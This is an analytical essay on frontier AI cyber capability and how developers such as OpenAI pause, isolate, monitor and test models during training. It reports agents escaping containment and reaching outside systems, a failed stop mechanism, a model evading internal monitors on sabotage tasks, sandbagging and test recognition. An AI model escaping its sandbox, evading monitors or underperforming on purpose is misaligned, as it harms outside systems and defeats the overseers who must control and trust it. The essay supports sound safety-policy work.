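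In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level through the kind of novel end-to-end attack that Zero Energy tested in part. It can also do so if, without human help, it finds unknown flaws at all levels of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develops working exploits for them.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls at that point and then ran more tests. Because Astra might have read about the flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra developed complete exploits for them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser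 and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level.

The threshold would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July. Astra was not involved, so the agents that escaped came from models OpenAI had not rated Critical, and the framework's rule about development did not apply to them. A model can evidently cause harm during training or testing well before it can attack hardened systems.

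### Pausing and securing the training process

The table shows the main decisions. The dates of the first three pauses come from OpenAI's statements at the time, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The end date of the September pause comes from a later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
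| After the July incident | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access; also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
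| 28 August | Restarted the large run, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

OpenAI's August statement concerns reinforcement learning and does not mention a pause in pretraining. The company considered reinforcement learning runs especially risky because they can combine a capable model with tools and access to sensitive systems or networks. During pretraining, a model only predicts text and cannot act on anything. The statement's focus on reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that OpenAI thinks hacking ability comes from that stage.

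The September pause was broader, as it also covered use of the most capable models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the mechanism for stopping the model had failed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to pause to 25 September and quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional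 safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

A pause gives the developer time to improve the controls on training but does not make the model less capable, so the value of the pause depends on those controls. OpenAI's controls fall into three groups: isolation, monitoring and encryption.

Isolation limits what a model can reach. OpenAI now separates risky work from the internet and from its other internal networks, and designs the barriers so that a single failure should not let a model out. The September incident shows how hard isolation is when a model is very good at hacking. Since then, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has run frontier training without live internet access and has used its strongest models to keep testing the barriers.

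Monitoring is meant to catch what isolation misses. Under the August rules, automated systems examine a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning, with a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is short compared with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to solve Zero Energy, but a model can send a file to the wrong place in far less time. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

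OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement therefore covers models below Critical, unlike the framework's rule about development. But monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what the model is doing. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. *Safety overview* reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

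Encryption protects the saved checkpoints from theft. A thief with a usable copy would avoid OpenAI's monitors and account checks, and could train the refusals away.

All three controls work the same way whichever stage produced the hacking ability, which is their main advantage over filtering and omission. They also require more compute and cause delays. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. In mid-August, a significant number of its research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work moved first. Defenders also lost time because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced security functions.

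### Whether controls only move the work elsewhere

Critics can object that developers can make up for a control on one stage at another. Developers who filter out security text can teach the same skills later through practice. Those who leave out hacking tasks can get much of the ability from programming tasks, and those who train less can let the model work for longer.

Combining controls makes such substitution harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data and scrambling the model's processing of dangerous text protected against different attacks, and worked better together than alone. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents containing the answers. A rule based on what a model can do avoids part of the problem, because it applies however the model got the ability. Under OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example,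 a model that reaches the threshold through pretraining alone needs the same safeguards as one that reaches it through practice at hacking.

Stopping the work from moving to another developer is harder. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Not all of its rivals followed its example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That argument has looked weaker since October, when Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Axios also notes that neither company was stopping development.

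A developer that pauses briefly would probably lose little ground to competitors. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause add up to about 20 days. If a rival's models kept improving at the rate AISI measured up to February 2026, with time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, those horizons would grow by about 10% in that time. This figure is rough because the pauses did not stop all of OpenAI's work and the newest models have exceeded AISI's trend. By the same calculation, however, a short pause gives defenders very little extra time before someone else builds an equally capable model.

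When OpenAI isolates and monitors its own training runs, its agents are less likely to break into other people's systems, whatever its competitors do. This makes the case for isolation and monitoring stronger than the case for giving up capability. Leaving hacking tasks out of a company's training may achieve little if an equally capable model soon becomes available elsewhere, and defenders who depend on that company's models would have weaker tools in the meantime.

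Common rules would reduce each developer's incentive to continue while others stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do. But political support is uncertain. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. American rules would also not directly bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking in October. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, which falls well short of common limits on training.

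## When to test a model during development

OpenAI's rule about Critical models applies during development, so it works only if the company finds out what a model can do before the model is finished. A test just before release can still stop a bad release, but by then the developer's staff may have used the model for weeks, and the model will have been trained to use tools for longer than that.

### Why a test before release comes too late

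Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before any customer did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use inside the company for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks, including work on model training and security. If Anthropic had waited until just before release to test the model's hacking ability, much of that use would have happened before it had the results.

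A rule that requires tests only before release would not cover models that are never released. The July incident at OpenAI mainly involved a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Developers also sometimes run models in larger set-ups than they offer to the public. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A test that gives one agent one task may underestimate what such a group can do.

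A single early test isn't enough either, because it goes out of date. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an attack that the earlier one never had, and AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimates as much as a new release can. In August, four weeks before Astra's release, a few days of internal tests indicated that the model might be Critical, which gave OpenAI time to tighten its controls.

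### Testing a model that can't yet act as an agent

Testing straight after pretraining lets a developer check a model before it has had access to any tools, but the results can be misleadingly low. A freshly pretrained model may make up a command's output instead of waiting for it, so it can score close to zero on a cyber range however much it knows about security. The developer then has to estimate what later training will bring out, and every method of estimating this has its own errors.

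One way is light fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a copy of the model on a small set of ordinary tool-use runs, with no security content, and gives that copy the hacking tests. This removes the clumsiness with tools that held back Muzsai and colleagues' model early in its training. The tests can still underestimate the model's ability, since SFT on unsuitable examples made agents worse in two of the experiments described earlier. They can also overestimate it if a stronger model produced the examples, because the copy may pick up some of that model's skill. Using the same examples for every new model makes the results easier to compare, though it doesn't remove these errors.

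Evaluators can also give the model many attempts. If it occasionally completes a step of an attack, reinforcement learning may later make that step reliable. This method works much better for single steps than for whole attacks, because a model that usually gets each step right may still almost never complete the full sequence. Repeated failure on a step doesn't prove the model is safe, since later training may add the missing ability. Occasional success may also not become reliable with training. Muzsai and colleagues' model solved few of its easy puzzles consistently even after its training.

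Large token budgets help least at this stage. A model that hasn't practiced long runs may get stuck early and waste the rest of its budget. An evaluator who sees no gain from raising the budget from 2 million to 100 million tokens therefore shouldn't expect the same result from the finished model.

The best forecast probably comes from putting the new pretrained model through all of the previous model's post-training. That takes far more compute, and the forecast still leaves out the effect of anything new in the later stages. In the earlier invented example of two releases, this forecast would have been 16 points too low on the hacking test. The developer could add those 16 points as a margin next time, although a margin based on one or two past releases would be very rough.

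OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It calls for the best available tools, the highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes examples of elicitation that include extra test-time compute, better tools and fine-tuning. For an unfinished model, the likely attacker is someone who steals a checkpoint and trains it further. Fine-tuning before the test therefore measures the capability that attacker could get, in addition to helping forecast the finished model.

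### Total compute and reinforcement-learning compute

Training compute is the easiest trigger to write into law because a developer can plan it in advance and count it afterwards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so needs stricter oversight, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so reinforcement learning counts too. A model that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and another 3 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning passes the threshold during reinforcement learning.

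The threshold determines which models the rules cover, though, and is of little use for deciding when to test them. The largest models pass 10^25 FLOP before pretraining ends, so the threshold can't help time any later tests. It may also cover more models than intended. The European policy think tank interface estimated that it would cover about 33 models, whereas the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had expected the rules to apply to 5 to 15 providers.

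A developer could instead test whenever total compute grows by some multiple. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

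How well a compute multiple works as a trigger for testing depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses for its newest models. The public figures are old and vary widely. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining it, and xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, as being at the scale of pretraining. If a developer tests a model after pretraining and then uses 10% as much compute on reinforcement learning, total compute grows 1.1-fold. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the total doubles. A fourfold trigger wouldn't prompt another test in either case, even if the model had gone from never completing an attack to usually completing it.

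This is a good reason to count reinforcement-learning compute separately and test each time it doubles. If the stage runs from 1 unit of compute to 16, the developer would test at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Most of these tests come early, when the model is changing quickly relative to the training it has already had. But much of the compute goes into generating attempts, so longer tasks raise the count without necessarily teaching the model more. New kinds of training task can also matter more than extra compute, and Zhuo and colleagues improved three models at CTF tasks with only 486 example runs. A developer should therefore also test after a major change in the training tasks, however little compute it has used since the last test.

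### Other possible triggers

Testing at fixed time intervals is a useful backup because it catches improvements that nobody counts as training, such as better tools around a model. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. But a reinforcement learning run can change a single model much faster, so elapsed time can't be the only trigger for testing.

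A jump on a quick test is a more direct sign, because it measures the model instead of what went into it. But it is hard to find a quick test on which scores still have room to rise. CTF scores are close to saturation, and small gains on easy tasks can come with large gains on long attacks. In the earlier 32-step calculation, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubled the chance of completing the attack. On a test of single steps, that is a rise of only two points, and an evaluator would need roughly 900 step attempts at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It helps to look at the failure rate, which falls by more than half, and to test steps that models still often get wrong.

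Developers should test a model when it gains new tools or network access, even if its weights haven't changed, because a model connected to a command line can do things it can't do in a chat window. The clearest case is when staff first use a model. At OpenAI, a model that moves from research to staff use gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

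However, even the first use by staff comes after most of the agentic reinforcement learning, during which the model already has tools. The developer should therefore test the model before the first large training run with tools. The model is hard to test well at that point, so the developer has to rely on light fine-tuning and single-step tests, and allow a wide margin for error.

### What the current frameworks require

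The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most explicit rules on timing. It is voluntary, and following it helps a developer demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but does not prove it conclusively. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They also carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market. The results of the lighter tests can lead to an earlier full assessment.

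The Code gives six examples of what a trigger point can be based on: time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute and affordances (what the model can access and do). Each developer must choose its own trigger points and justify them. The Code therefore calls for tests of unfinished models, but a developer could pick widely spaced triggers, and the lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation. A weak test of a checkpoint that can barely use tools might satisfy the rule and reveal very little. The developer must give the EU's AI Office its full framework, including the trigger points, within five business days of confirming it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the European Commission starts enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

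OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code is less specific. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is a model getting around oversight.

The Preparedness Framework goes further in some respects and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. It covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. OpenAI will also test a checkpoint during development, but only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A good forecast needs an earlier test to start from. Similarly, the framework covers minor updates if their capability has risen by an unexpectedly large amount, which OpenAI can't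 know without testing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

In November, OpenAI described a more regular system in which both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names these three stages. Before staff use, the company tests whether the model gets around restrictions, replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and checks whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. These tests mainly measure propensity and oversight. A model could pass them all and still be very capable at hacking, so the review also needs up-to-date capability results. Before release, OpenAI does further safety tests and looks again at the alerts from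 internal use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), outside parties also test its most capable models at this stage.

The stage review doesn't set a test within the research stage, where reinforcement learning happens. A separate proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* from September, comes closer by arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presents this as a goal it's working towards, and was still developing the framework.

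Anthropic now issues risk reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The April report on Mythos Preview draws on evidence from before and during training. Anthropic checked the training tasks for ways to cheat before using them, and monitored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It judged these acceptable at that level of capability but not for much stronger models. This evidence concerns the risk that the model itself acts harmfully, so it is closer to a test of propensity than to a series of hacking scores from successive checkpoints.

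METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research, but not of models that reach only its thresholds for hacking.

Outsiders see little of what these tests find. OpenAI commits to publishing results for major deployments, including the scope of testing and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary. The commitment doesn't cover checkpoints it tests and then abandons. OpenAI announced the August results on Astra anyway, which was unusual. Anthropic's public risk report also has redactions, some to protect commercial information. If companies published even one hacking score from before and after reinforcement learning, outsiders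 would have better evidence of which stage matters than most of their current comparisons provide.

### How many attempts a test needs

A test may miss an ability because it included too few attempts. The table applies the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of attempts in the test.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 59 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
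|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | 14 |

Evaluators commonly give a model ten attempts at a cyber range. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten more often than not, and ten failures are good evidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed all ten of its attempts at Cooling Tower, so its true success rate there could have been as high as about 26%.

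Whether a 5% success rate is worth detecting depends on how much failed attempts hurt the attacker. At that rate, a model needs 20 attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt cost $429, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's solves of Zero Energy, one success would cost about $8,600. That's cheap for an attacker who can fail without consequences, such as one working on a private copy of a program. A 5% success rate is much less useful against a defended network, where the first few failures might give the attacker away.

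### An illustrative test plan

If a developer saved 20 checkpoints between the end of pretraining and release, testing each one with 59 attempts at a long attack would cost about $506,000, at $429 per attempt. Most of that money would pay for testing models that have changed little since the last test or can't yet work as agents.

The developer can instead run a cheap test on every checkpoint. For example, a test of 200 short tasks with one attempt each would cost $400 per checkpoint, assuming $2 per task. Some tasks would be single steps from longer attacks, with the earlier steps already completed. Early checkpoints would first get the same light fine-tuning, whose cost is not included in the $400.

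A rise of at least 10 points in the cheap test's score since the last expensive test triggers another expensive test. If scores are near 50%, the difference between two runs of the cheap test has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone would set off the trigger in about 2% of checks. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is less than half. Any one check would detect a true rise of 10 points only half the time, and a true rise of 15 points about 84% of the time, but a rise missed at one checkpoint can still be caught at the next.

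Each checkpoint is compared with the last expensive test because comparing it with the previous checkpoint could miss a gradual rise. If a model gained 4 points at each of ten checkpoints, 40 in all, each comparison with the previous checkpoint would have only about a 12% chance of setting off the trigger. Measured from the last expensive test, the same model would be up 20 points by the fifth checkpoint, and a rise that large sets off the trigger about 98% of the time.

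The developer also runs the expensive test before staff first use the model and again before release, regardless of the cheap test scores. If a jump in those scores triggers one more expensive test, the three expensive tests cost about $76,000 and the 20 cheap ones cost $8,000. The total of about $84,000 is roughly a sixth of the cost of running the expensive test every time.

A developer can save more by running the 59 attempts in batches of ten and stopping at the first confirmed success. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in the first batch, which would save 49 attempts, or about $21,000. Batching takes longer if the model keeps failing. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per solve, six batches would take almost 11 days, compared with less than two days for all 59 attempts in parallel.

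As in the EU Code, lighter tests can lead to a full assessment, but this adds numbers that a developer can commit to. The developer should also decide in advance what will happen if the model succeeds, such as giving it no new tools and not letting staff use it until the safeguards are ready. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code lets developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but setting criteria beforehand keeps them from changing that decision when a release is close.

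These numbers are only illustrative. The attempts at one range aren't fully independent, because success may depend on whether a model notices one particular weakness. Several ranges with fewer attempts each would give better evidence than 59 attempts at one. Failed attempts may also use more of the budget than successful ones, because the model keeps going until none is left.

### Objections to testing more often

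Running the tests in this plan costs very little compared with training a leading model, so running costs are a weak objection for large companies. Building the tests is harder. Zero Energy took five months to build, and it already can't distinguish between models at the level of the two Astras. Testing 20 checkpoints will also make a developer's cheap test less useful sooner. If staff start choosing training tasks or checkpoints partly by its score, the score will stop being a reliable guide to longer attacks.

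Delay is a more serious problem. Three expensive tests of almost two days each would add more than five days if training stopped for each one, and longer if the attempts ran in batches. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards was taking longer, and that the company accepts slower releases in exchange for better evidence. The developer can avoid most of the delay by continuing to train the model in isolation during each test and holding back only new access. The model may have improved by the time the results arrive, so the results need a margin for those extra days of training.

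Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In tests of propensity, this could make a model look more law-abiding than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this as an issue for fixed tests. The company combines those tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Capability tests can underestimate a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. The OpenAI framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Developers can base such an estimate on results from single steps. If a model fails every full attack but completes each of the 32 steps 97% of the time when tested separately, multiplying the success rates gives an expected completion rate of about 38%. Sandbagging or difficulty with long runs could explain the gap,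 but the developer should plan for the 38% until it knows which. Frequent testing also helps because it can reveal a sudden fall in hacking scores while programming scores keep rising, which the developer should investigate.

Testing more often also means running a capable hacking agent more often. OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic's four incidents began with security tests. The cheap tests in the plan can mostly be closed puzzles that need no network. The expensive ones need a network, so the developer has to secure the test environment against a model stronger than the last one it tested.
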